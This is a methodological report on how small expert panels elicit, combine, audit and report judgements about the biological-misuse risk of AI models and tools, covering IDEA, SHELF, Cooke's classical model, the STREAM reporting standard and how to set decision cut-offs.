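The medical panels are a good guide to what would happen if someone repeated an exercise such as the Global Risk Index, because both involve small groups of specialists sorting cases into categories of concern, with most cases outside the worst category. If a second panel also rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, but only ten were the same ones, the two panels would agree on whether a tool was Red for 51 of the 57, or 89%. Yet nearly a quarter of the first panel's Red tools would have lost that grade. The comparison isn't exact, because the doctors had clinical experience of the operations they judged, while nobody on a biological panel has seen the outcome in question. The medical results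 are therefore more likely to overstate than understate how consistent biological panels would be.

The sihek study is the closest of these cases in subject, since its experts had to give numerical estimates of pathogen risks with very little data. It involved only one panel and concerned birds, so its exact figures have little bearing on misuse. But it shows that seven specialists may disagree widely about a probability, and that discussion may not bring their estimates closer.

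An organiser who can find 18 suitable experts could learn how far these results apply by running two panels of nine, as Shekelle and colleagues did with three. The panels would score the same tools without contact with each other. The organiser could still average all 18 scores afterwards, so the comparison would take little extra work beyond running a second discussion.

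## Collecting and combining the judgements of a few experts

An organiser with seven or eight suitable experts still has to decide whether they should talk to one another and how to combine their answers. Amazon's raters worked separately, and the organisers averaged their marks, adding another rater after a large disagreement. Several formal methods require more of the experts. These methods suit small panels, since most such exercises use three to seven people, according to *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* (Marcoci, Vercammen and colleagues, 2022).

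### The four steps of IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tried the protocol with 76 people who forecast 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of starfish at one site (*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*).

In the first step, each expert studies the question and answers it privately. The answer has four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the truth lies between the low and high values. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident when they had to state this chance themselves. The organiser then converts everyone's range to the same level of confidence, usually 80%:

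80% lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest value) × 80 ÷ stated confidence

The upper bound works the same way. Suppose an expert thinks that between 4% and 25% of novices would complete a task. Their best guess is 10%, and they are 60% confident in the range. The converted range is 2% to 30%.

The formula works badly for very small numbers. If an expert's best guess is 0.3%, with a range of 0.1% to 1% and 50% confidence, the converted lower bound is below zero. Hemming and colleagues cut such ranges off at the lowest possible value. Converting on a logarithmic scale seems better for biological risk, and in this example it gives a range of about 0.05% to 2%.

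In the second step, a facilitator shows the group everyone's answers under code names and asks the experts who gave the highest and lowest answers to explain their reasoning. The group doesn't have to reach agreement. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the organiser averages the second estimates.

Even averaging needs some care. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 5% to 25% and another's is 40% to 60%. Averaging the endpoints gives 22.5% to 42.5%, but each expert would see only about a one-in-eight chance that the true value lies in that range. Averaging the two probability distributions instead gives a much wider range that reflects both opinions.

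### How Delphi and SHELF differ

In a Delphi process, experts answer anonymously in rounds, often until their answers stop changing much, and they usually don't talk to each other. This protects them from a dominant colleague, but makes it harder to notice when two of them have understood a question differently.

The Sheffield method, SHELF, relies on a meeting. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the steps. The experts practise on a toy problem and declare their interests, expertise and evidence. Each then privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarter of the probability). The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group. The experts discuss the curves, then try to agree on what a rational,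 impartial observer would believe after hearing everything they had said. They check what the agreed curve implies and adjust it if necessary.

| Method | Contact between experts | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Anonymous summaries between rounds | Usually the average of the last round |
| IDEA | Moderated discussion | Average of private second estimates |
| SHELF | Meeting | One distribution that the group agrees on |
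| Cooke's classical model | Little or none before they answer | Average weighted by results on seed questions |

SHELF's imaginary observer lets experts agree on one answer without abandoning their own opinions. But a panel on biological misuse may contain two groups with good reasons for different answers, and a single agreed curve can hide their disagreement. IDEA seems safer for such a panel because the organiser gets two private answers from every expert.

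### What discussion does to the answers

Discussion can catch mistakes that averaging would keep. One participant in the reef study forecast 60 starfish per survey, then corrected this to 0.6 during the discussion. The true figure was 0.14. In a group of nine, the uncorrected error alone would have raised the average forecast by nearly seven starfish per survey.

But experts who have talked to each other are no longer independent. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a SaferAI workshop, on computer attacks rather than biology, that shows how misleading their agreement can be. Experts were told the hardest task from a cybersecurity test that a language model could solve, and estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating malware with the model's help. They were told to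 assume a 25% chance without it.

The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes for each of five tasks: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The table shows their answers for the fourth task.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. An organiser who had run only Group B would have seen perfect agreement on 33%. Group A had come to think that a model this capable would greatly help criminals with limited skills. Group B thought that the test tasks were isolated puzzles and that real operations were messier. Biologists have much the same dispute about what a high score on a written virology test means for laboratory work.

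Five people are too few to show how often this happens. Nine experts attended, but two left halfway through and SaferAI excluded two others who had misread the question. SaferAI confirmed the misreading only after the workshop, so five minutes of discussion per task was not enough to correct it. By the fourth task, even the "before" answers were not independent, because each group had already discussed three similar tasks.

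Discussion doesn't always have this effect. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, Burgman and colleagues describe a forecasting tournament in which groups of about ten people discussed world events online, mostly by posting comments on a website. Answers within a group were about as closely related after discussion as before. Posting comments may put less pressure on people than a live conversation.

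Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels of at least ten experts who had answered questions with known answers. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to do best in panels whose members were generally well calibrated, but worst in poorly calibrated panels. An organiser who can't check any answers doesn't know which kind of panel they have.

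The organiser should calculate reliability from the first private answers, because an ICC based on answers given after a discussion partly measures how persuasive the discussion was.

### Whether second answers are better

In the reef study, 58 people completed both rounds and 44 of them changed at least one best guess. Of those 44, 36 became more accurate overall and eight became less accurate. The typical person improved on two thirds of the guesses they changed. Groups gained less. Six of the eight groups became slightly more accurate, but the typical group average improved on only 52% of the questions where it changed. Pooling the guesses of all 58 people did no better than the average group of five to nine.

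In the forecasting tournament, most participants who changed their answers moved closer to the truth. Participants who commented more and shared more material made better forecasts, although the keener ones may already have been better forecasters.

Neither study had a control group that answered twice without discussion. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the question again.

Bolger, Rowe and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment on group size in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (2023). They asked 252 people recruited online ten yes-or-no questions about upcoming events. After answering a question, each person saw 6 to 18 earlier answers with reasons, as if they were in a group of 7 to 19. In every case, two thirds of these answers contradicted the participant's own.

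Participants changed at most slightly more than one in ten answers. About as many changes were for the better as for the worse, and group size had no detectable effect on accuracy. Larger groups of experts could still be useful. The participants weren't specialists, and they could only answer yes or no, so they couldn't adjust an answer partway. The larger "groups" also mostly repeated the same few reasons, while a real tenth expert might add a new one.

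Bolger and colleagues also describe a 1982 study by Boje and Murnighan that compared groups of 3, 7 and 11 people. Larger groups were slightly less accurate but more confident. The study had at most seven groups of each size, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

On this evidence, discussion helps mainly by exposing misunderstandings. The largest corrections in the reef study usually came from clearing up an ambiguous question. An organiser could probably get much of that benefit by letting experts discuss what a question means before anyone reveals an estimate.

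### Cooke's classical model

Heuff used the classical model, which weights experts by their results on seed questions. Each expert answers these along with the questions of interest, giving a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile for every question. The truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th percentile and the median 45% of the time, between the median and the 95th percentile 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time.

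The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit this pattern. For each of the four intervals, let s be the share of true answers that fell there and p the expected share. With M seed questions, the mismatch is:

mismatch = 2 × M × sum of [s × ln(s ÷ p)]

The score is the approximate probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's percentiles were right. It is calculated from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near zero means the expert's ranges are probably wrong.

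An expert could do well on this test by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. Let r be the share of the full range of possible values that each interval covers:

information = sum of [p × ln(p ÷ r)]

The score is higher when an expert concentrates probability in a small part of the range. The organiser averages it over the questions and multiplies the average by the expert's calibration score. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get a weight of zero. For the rest, the organiser divides each expert's product by the total of the remaining products to get that expert's weight.

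*An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives information scores for four experts who estimate the same percentage. The table adds invented results on ten seed questions, assuming each expert was equally informative on all of them. The cut-off is 0.05.

| Expert | 5th percentile, median, 95th | True answers in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Weight |
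|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 15, 25 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.21 | 0% |
| 2 | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.14 | 44% |
| 3 | 15, 17, 75 | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 11% |
| 4 | 30, 50, 70 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 45% |

Expert 1 has the highest information score, but their ranges contained only four of the ten true answers, so their estimate gets no weight in the model. Combining the other three experts' estimates gives a median of about 49%, compared with about 40% if all four were weighted equally.

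Experts 2 and 4 each gave ranges that contained eight of the true answers. Expert 2's calibration score is less than half of expert 4's only because too many true answers fell just below expert 2's medians. If two of them had fallen just above, expert 2's weight would have been 62%. The weights depend on such differences, although Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into them.

### Performance weights or equal weights

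Hanea and Nane found that 73% of 322 experts in past studies had calibration scores below 0.05. Only 6.7% of the combined estimates did, and a third of those used equal weights. Combining the experts' estimates therefore improved calibration a great deal, whichever weights the organisers used.

The advantage of performance weights is smaller. Across 63 studies with at least ten seed questions, they gave clearly better calibration than equal weights in 51% and clearly worse calibration in 8%. In the rest, the difference was too small to matter. Performance weights also usually gave more informative results. Like Heuff's, this comparison favours performance weights because it tests them on the same questions used to set them. But Hanea, Burgman and colleagues cite a fairer analysis that tested the weights on questions that had not been used to set them. Performance weights did better in 54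 of the 73 studies in that analysis.

Cooke, who devised the method, reports that in 49 studies the average error was 3.8 times the true value with equal weights and 2.2 times with performance weights. But the difference could come from a handful of questions. The same paper shows that averages of experts' percentage errors don't stabilise as forecasts accumulate, because a few enormous errors dominate them.

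Williams and colleagues report that Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten seed questions are too few to tell experts apart, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. In a 2008 analysis by Clemen, the classical model gave more informative but less well calibrated results than weighting experts equally.

Performance weights seem worth using when the experts estimate measurable quantities and the organiser has at least 15 good seed questions, the minimum that Hanea and Nane recommend for most studies. Otherwise, equal weights are the sensible default. Weighting experts by seniority or self-rated expertise is harder to defend. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise usefully predicted accuracy.

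### Three experts, two methods

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF with the classical model while planning a trial of a new test for motor neurone disease. Three specialists privately answered ten seed questions about how often the disease occurs and how doctors diagnose it. They then met and answered the same questions as a group using SHELF. For each question, Williams and colleagues calculated the classical model's weights for the specialists from their private answers to the other nine questions.

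SHELF did best on two of the three scoring measures, and the classical model did best on the third, which was based only on the error of the median. On the other two, equal weights did about as well as the classical model.

The comparison slightly favours SHELF because the experts were seeing the questions for the second time when they used it. A second round of private answers would have shown how much of the gain came from agreeing on a single answer. Three experts and ten questions are also very little evidence for choosing between methods.

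The classical model gave expert 1 no weight and split the total almost evenly between the other two experts. Four of the seed questions asked for a number of people per 100,000, and the other six asked for percentages. Expert 1's answers differed sharply from the others' on the four per-100,000 questions. Without those four questions, expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 45%.

The three experts' views moved closer together when they discussed these questions. Expert 1 may simply have struggled with the unfamiliar scale. If so, the classical model treated a fixable misunderstanding as a lack of expertise. An organiser who wants performance weights should therefore let experts practise with every format first.

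### Finding seed questions for biological misuse

Hanea and Nane say the best seed questions are predictions in the same field as the questions of interest, with answers that will arrive soon after the exercise. They consider facts about the past from a neighbouring field a last resort. They also want seed questions to have the same format as the questions of interest, because someone who is good at one kind of estimate may be bad at another.

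The organiser can find few questions of the first kind about biological misuse, because the outcomes that matter most have not occurred. A 1-to-5 rating of a tool's danger can't have a seed question, because nobody can observe the true rating. The organiser has to use related quantities that can be measured, such as an AI model's score on an unpublished test, the share of novices who complete a laboratory task, or the number of laboratory accidents in a forthcoming official report.

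Parry and colleagues' survey about the Active Site trial was close to this approach, but a single trial yields only a few results, and the survey's best forecasters still disagreed widely about the risk of an epidemic. Weighting experts by how well they forecast laboratory results is reasonable for judgements of capability, but much harder to justify for judgements of how many people would attempt an attack.

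Seed questions also have practical drawbacks. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) cites advice that 20 questions are a reasonable day's work, so 15 seed questions would leave room for five others. The specialists who help write the seed questions can't serve on the panel, which is a loss in a field where there are so few of them. An expert who worked on an unpublished experiment used for a seed question would already know the answer.

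Five or six seed questions are too few to calculate weights, but enough to reveal serious overconfidence, so they could still be useful for feedback. An expert whose 90% ranges miss four answers out of six has good reason to widen the next ranges.

### Language models as extra experts

SaferAI's later method, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, uses IDEA with human experts. It adds a simulated Delphi study, in which language models play the experts, because too few people understand both AI and the risk in question. SaferAI intends to use the models' estimates only after comparing them with those of human experts.

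Simulated experts cost little and can answer hundreds of questions, but they may not add independent judgement. Telling one model to answer as a virologist and then as a police officer changes what it emphasises, but both answers draw on the same training. If simulated experts share 80% of their error variance, fifty of them are worth about 1.2 independent experts. Using models from several companies should help, but probably not in proportion to the number of companies, because the models were trained on much of the same text. That text includes the writing of human experts, so the models may also repeat the human panel's mistakes.

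Comparing the models with a human panel doesn't resolve this. A model that closely matches the panel may be a good substitute for it, but combining the model's answers with the panel's then adds little information. It is also unclear which humans the model should match. In SaferAI's workshop, the five final answers to the fourth task averaged 48%, and each was at least seven points from that average.

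Seed questions would be a better test. The organiser could give the same seed questions to people and models and check whether they make the same errors. If the models are accurate and err on different questions from the people, their judgements are worth including in the average. The answers would have to be unpublished, since a model may have learned published ones in training.

Another useful check is whether an expert notices false estimates. SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a cyber risk model, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the model to a human expert, who objected to all three. Organisers could run the same check on simulated experts, which might accept a false number if the explanation sounds plausible.

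Until such tests are available, a language model is more useful for contributing to the discussion than for supplying an estimate to be averaged with the experts' estimates. It can suggest an objection that nobody has raised, and the human experts can decide whether it is any good.

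## Reporting a small-panel result and checking someone else's

An outsider who reads that a panel gave a tool an average score of 3.4 out of 5 can't tell how many people scored the tool, who chose them or how much they disagreed. Medical researchers have two checklists for reporting such details. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024), lists 35 items to report about any exercise in which a group tries to reach consensus. The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS) list 15 items about raters and their scores. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, by Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), uses GRRAS to describe how three specialists classified breast biopsies.

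Panels that judge dangerous biological capability seem to have no checklist of their own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives evaluators guidance from nine countries and the European Union, but it excludes expert capability assessments and human uplift studies. The table below adapts the medical checklists to a biological panel and adds the assignment rule and the cut-off.

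| What to state | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| The number of raters for each item | Whether a score comes from two people or ten |
| How the organisers found experts, how many they invited and how many finished | Whose opinions the panel represents |
| The rule that decided who scored what | Whether the scores can separate field from judge |
| Conflicts of interest, including the organisers' | Whether scores follow interests |
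| Each rater's scores before and after discussion | How far the experts agreed independently |
| Agreement between raters, with its margin of error | How far the scores would repeat |
| The cut-off, the date someone set it, and each item's distance from it | Which verdicts could easily have gone the other way |

Gattrell and colleagues reported how many people took part at different stages of their own exercise. They invited 133 people and 72 agreed to take part, but only 58 completed the first round and 51 the third. A reader who saw only "a panel of 72" would overestimate how many people cast the final votes. They also reported that the steering committee restored an item about patient involvement that the panel had not approved, since its 76% support in the last round fell short of the 80% threshold. Readers can therefore see that the committee made this decision, and can disagree with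 it.

Scores from before the discussion are easy to lose. Oster and colleagues' three pathologists first classified every biopsy independently, then discussed the disputed ones until they agreed, so the final diagnoses alone would show perfect agreement. An organiser who records only the final scores can't recover the earlier ones. This is one reason *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* advises researchers to settle matters such as what to record before a study starts. Publishing the data need not be difficult. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026) put anonymised votes from both rounds of its Delphi study online.

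An agreement figure needs a margin of error because small panels measure agreement imprecisely. If two raters score each of ten tools and the ICC is 0.50, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.84, so the raters may agree very well or not at all. With 57 tools and the same ICC, the interval would be about 0.28 to 0.67.

### What the STREAM standard requires

STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of AI models on chemical and biological questions. Outside experts, 23 in all, commented on drafts. The standard has 28 criteria, and for each one a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum and a full point for giving most of the further detail.

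When experts grade a model's answers, the developer must at least report their qualifications and affiliations, outline their instructions and say whether they knew whose answers they were grading. For full marks, the developer must also report the number of graders, how it recruited them, how many graded each answer independently and how it settled disagreements. A developer can get half a point for stating only whether agreement between graders was high, but full marks normally require a statistic.

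McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who compare a model with human experts to report how many people took the test, what they specialised in and how they were recruited. Developers should disclose anything likely to bias the sample, such as recruiting everyone from one research group. They should also report the experts' scores with a margin of error, the time and resources the experts had, and what motivated the experts to try hard.

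A developer without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. One option is a threshold set by experts, as long as the developer describes the method. McCaslin and colleagues think systematically collected expert opinion, for example from a Delphi process, can be especially credible. They also point out that comparing the model with earlier models can let the accepted level of capability creep upwards if each new model only has to resemble the last one.

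Thresholds set by experts are likely to become more important, because a human baseline no longer shows how worrying a model's ability is once the model beats every expert. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models have far surpassed PhD-level experts on some tasks in chemistry and biology. Test questions can also become too easy. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in dual-use biology tests were no longer informative.

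McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with invented sample text. In one sample, eight biosecurity experts agree over three Delphi rounds that a score of 45–65% is moderately concerning and anything higher is highly concerning. The panel is fictional, so those numbers shouldn't be quoted as real thresholds. The sample omits the experts' first answers, so a reader can't tell how far apart they began.

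Another invented sample reports high agreement between graders, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81. The graders also excluded 7% of responses because they couldn't agree on a score, and it is unclear whether the 0.81 includes them. Dropping disputed responses raises agreement and may remove the hardest cases, so a real report should give alpha with and without the disputed responses.

The criteria for graders don't require a developer to report who graded which answer, which is an important gap for biological panels. A developer could get full marks while sending every virology answer to virologists, and nobody could then check for an own-field effect.

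McCaslin and colleagues say that a report on a highly flawed evaluation can still meet the standard, provided that it gives readers enough information to find the flaws. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a different reporting system, warns that developers may present complete documentation as evidence of a rigorous evaluation.

### What reviewers found in model reports

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 are alternatives to each other. Sixteen were met at least partly by one or more reports, and no report met the other seven. For instance, none gave a sample question or stated what results would have changed the developer's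 conclusion.

The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23 applicable criteria at least partially, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. But the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favored Gemini.

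One version of a test can also hide progress that another shows. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology test in which each question had one correct choice. On the version SecureBio recommends, in which the model must select every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

The three reviewers had all helped write STREAM. The model reports came out before the standard did, so the review fairly represents what three relatively open companies disclosed without a checklist, but it is now more than a year old. Two reviewers assessed most of the tests independently, then all three settled the differences. They didn't report how often the first two had agreed, which a developer would be expected to report under STREAM.

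### An audit of five scores

Suppose five experts score a tool 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the decision-maker will restrict any tool that averages above 3.5. The mean is 3.4, so the decision-maker doesn't restrict this one. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.14 points, and dividing by the square root of five gives a standard error of 0.51. With only five scores, the 95% margin is 2.78 standard errors, or 1.4 points. The interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.8, which is most of the scale.

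A leave-one-out check removes each rater in turn and recalculates the mean:

new mean = old mean + (old mean − removed score) ÷ (number of raters − 1)

| Score removed | Mean of the other four | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.75 | Restrict |
| 3 (either one) | 3.5 | Don't restrict |
| 4 | 3.25 | Don't restrict |
| 5 | 3.0 | Don't restrict |

Removing the rater who gave the lowest score reverses the verdict, so it depends on one person's score. If the rule had been "3.5 or above", removing either rater who gave a 3 would also have reversed it. The verdict would also have changed if any rater who gave less than 5 had given one more point, because the mean would have risen to 3.6.

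This isn't a reason for the organiser to drop the lowest scorer, who may be the only one who noticed that the tool doesn't work. A verdict that passes the check can also still be wrong, since the check can't detect an error that all five experts share.

An outsider who knows only the mean and the number of raters can do part of this audit. If five raters score on a scale from 1 to 5, their mean might be 3.4. Removing one rater could raise it to at most 4.0, if that rater gave a 1, or lower it to at least 3.0, if that rater gave a 5. If the cut-off is between 3.0 and 4.0, one person may have decided the verdict.

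When each expert scores many items, the auditor should remove all of one expert's scores at once. For example, Gupta and colleagues could recalculate their technical experts' average for mass casualties 12 times, leaving out a different biologist each time, to see whether the average ever rises above the threshold. This check can't be done on Reflection AI's Beam trial, which had only one grader.

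### Reporting a tool as undecided

The entry for the tool in the example could read: "Undecided at a cut-off of 3.5. Five raters gave 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 before discussion (mean 3.4, 95% interval 2.0 to 4.8). Removing the rater who gave 2 would raise the mean above the cut-off." The decision-maker also needs a rule for how to treat undecided tools in the meantime, because without one they will in practice be unrestricted.

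If every tool with a cut-off inside its 95% interval counted as undecided, a panel of five that disagreed this much would decide almost nothing. The interval is wide partly because five scores give a poor estimate of how much raters usually differ. Three raters who all happened to give a 4 would produce an interval of zero width. It is better to estimate the usual scatter from all the tools together. If that also came to 1.14 points, the interval in the example would narrow to about 2.4 to 4.4. An organiser who can tolerate more mistakes could use an 80% interval, which would be about 2.7 to 4.1.

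More raters may not settle a case this close. If five more experts all gave the tool a 5, the mean would rise to 4.2, but the ordinary 95% interval would still start at 3.4. If the mean stayed at 3.4, the panel would need about 500 raters to shrink the margin of error to 0.1 points, the gap between the mean and the cut-off.

The organiser should therefore start by asking the people who gave 2 and 5 for their reasons. If one of them misread the question, a corrected score may be enough, and the report should show both the original and the correction. If they disagree about whether the tool works, someone may be able to test it. Extra raters are most useful when the disagreement looks like ordinary noise and the tool's true level could plausibly be half a point or more from the line. Even then, it takes about 20 raters to reduce the margin to half a point.

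The organiser should set the rule for adding raters before scoring begins. For example, the rule might be to draw three more raters by lot if the 80% interval includes the cut-off, and then stop. Otherwise, an organiser who wants a tool cleared can keep adding raters until the average falls enough. If five scores average 3.6, one more score of 3 lowers the average to 3.5, which is low enough to clear the tool.

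### Which mistake costs more

A panel can miss a dangerous tool or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. If both mistakes are equally costly, the decision-maker should restrict a tool when it is more likely than not to be above the line. If they are not, restriction is worthwhile when:

chance that the tool is above the line > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

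If missing a danger is three times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 4, so a 25% chance is enough to justify restricting the tool. In the example, the five scores imply about a 43% chance that the average of all similar experts would be above 3.5. The decision-maker would therefore not restrict the tool if the two errors were equally bad, but would restrict it if missing a danger were three times as bad.

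Moving the cut-off has the same effect. The table shows where it should go if the panel's scores are spread as they are in the example.

| Cost of a missed danger compared with a false alarm | Restrict when the chance exceeds | Cut-off with 5 raters | Cut-off with 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| Equal | 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Three times | 25% | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Nine times | 10% | 2.7 | 3.2 |

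A smaller panel needs a larger adjustment because its average is less certain. These figures assume the decision-maker knows nothing else about the tool. If most tools on the list are fairly harmless, with true levels averaging 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the chance in the example falls from 43% to about 26%. The calculation also treats every missed danger as equally bad, although missing a tool at 4.8 is presumably worse than missing one at 3.6.

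How heavily to weigh a missed danger against a false alarm is a value judgment, and expertise in viruses doesn't qualify anyone to make it. A false alarm might delay a vaccine project, while a missed danger might contribute to an epidemic. Experts can estimate how likely and how large those harms are, but someone accountable to the people affected should decide how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk. The right balance also depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of hiring software, where one employer may worry more about overlooking strong candidates and another about letting weak ones through.

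Leaving this choice to the panel also creates a practical problem, because the same caution can be counted twice. If each rater adds half a point to be on the safe side, the tool in the example scores 3.9. If the decision-maker has also lowered the cut-off to 3.1, nobody can tell from the scores how much of the caution came from the raters. Raters should give their best estimate and leave the safety margin to the decision-maker.

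But the decision-maker may be a company that wants to release its own model. The company would suffer much of the harm from a false alarm but little of the harm from an epidemic, so it has a reason to set the cut-off high. A regulator would be a better choice where one has the authority. Otherwise, the company should publish its cut-off and its reasons before the panel starts work. STREAM asks developers to report whether they set their thresholds before or after running a test.

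### Publishing scores for tools that nobody may name

Evaluators can publish scores while keeping the tools secret. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold hazardous test questions but describe how they made and checked them, with some invented examples if necessary. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the system under test.

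An organiser could publish a table with one row per rating. Each row would identify the tool, its category and the rater by code, record whether the tool was in the rater's own field, and give the scores before and after discussion. With these data, anyone could calculate the ICC, repeat the leave-one-out check and, if the design was crossed, estimate the own-field effect. RAND could do this for the Global Risk Index without naming its 57 tools.

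Codes alone may not conceal the tools' identities. If only one tool in the set assembles genomes, its category label identifies it, and its release date or size may too. Small categories should be merged, and codes should be assigned in random order. Raters are also easy to identify in a small field, so the table should show only whether a tool was in the rater's own field, not which field that was.

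Averages can reveal individual scores too. If a report gives a mean of 3.4 for five raters and 3.75 for the four who remained after a named expert withdrew, a reader can subtract 4 × 3.75 from 5 × 3.4 and learn that this expert gave a 2.

If even coded scores are too sensitive to publish, the organiser can publish totals, such as how many tools lie within half a point of the cut-off and how many verdicts change when one rater is left out. It can also publish every score for a few harmless anchor items, so that outsiders can compare the raters' judgements with their own.

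A tool's developer should normally see the tool's scores and the reasons for them, because the developer may spot a factual mistake. Reed and colleagues similarly sent each company their assessment of its report and invited objections before finalising the assessment.

A trusted body can check details that are withheld from the public. Under STREAM, a developer doesn't lose marks for leaving out sensitive details if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, that publicly vouches for them. For an expert panel, that party should have the original scores and recalculate the results. A statement that it recalculated the agreement figure and repeated the leave-one-out check for every tool is much more useful than a statement that it found the process sound.
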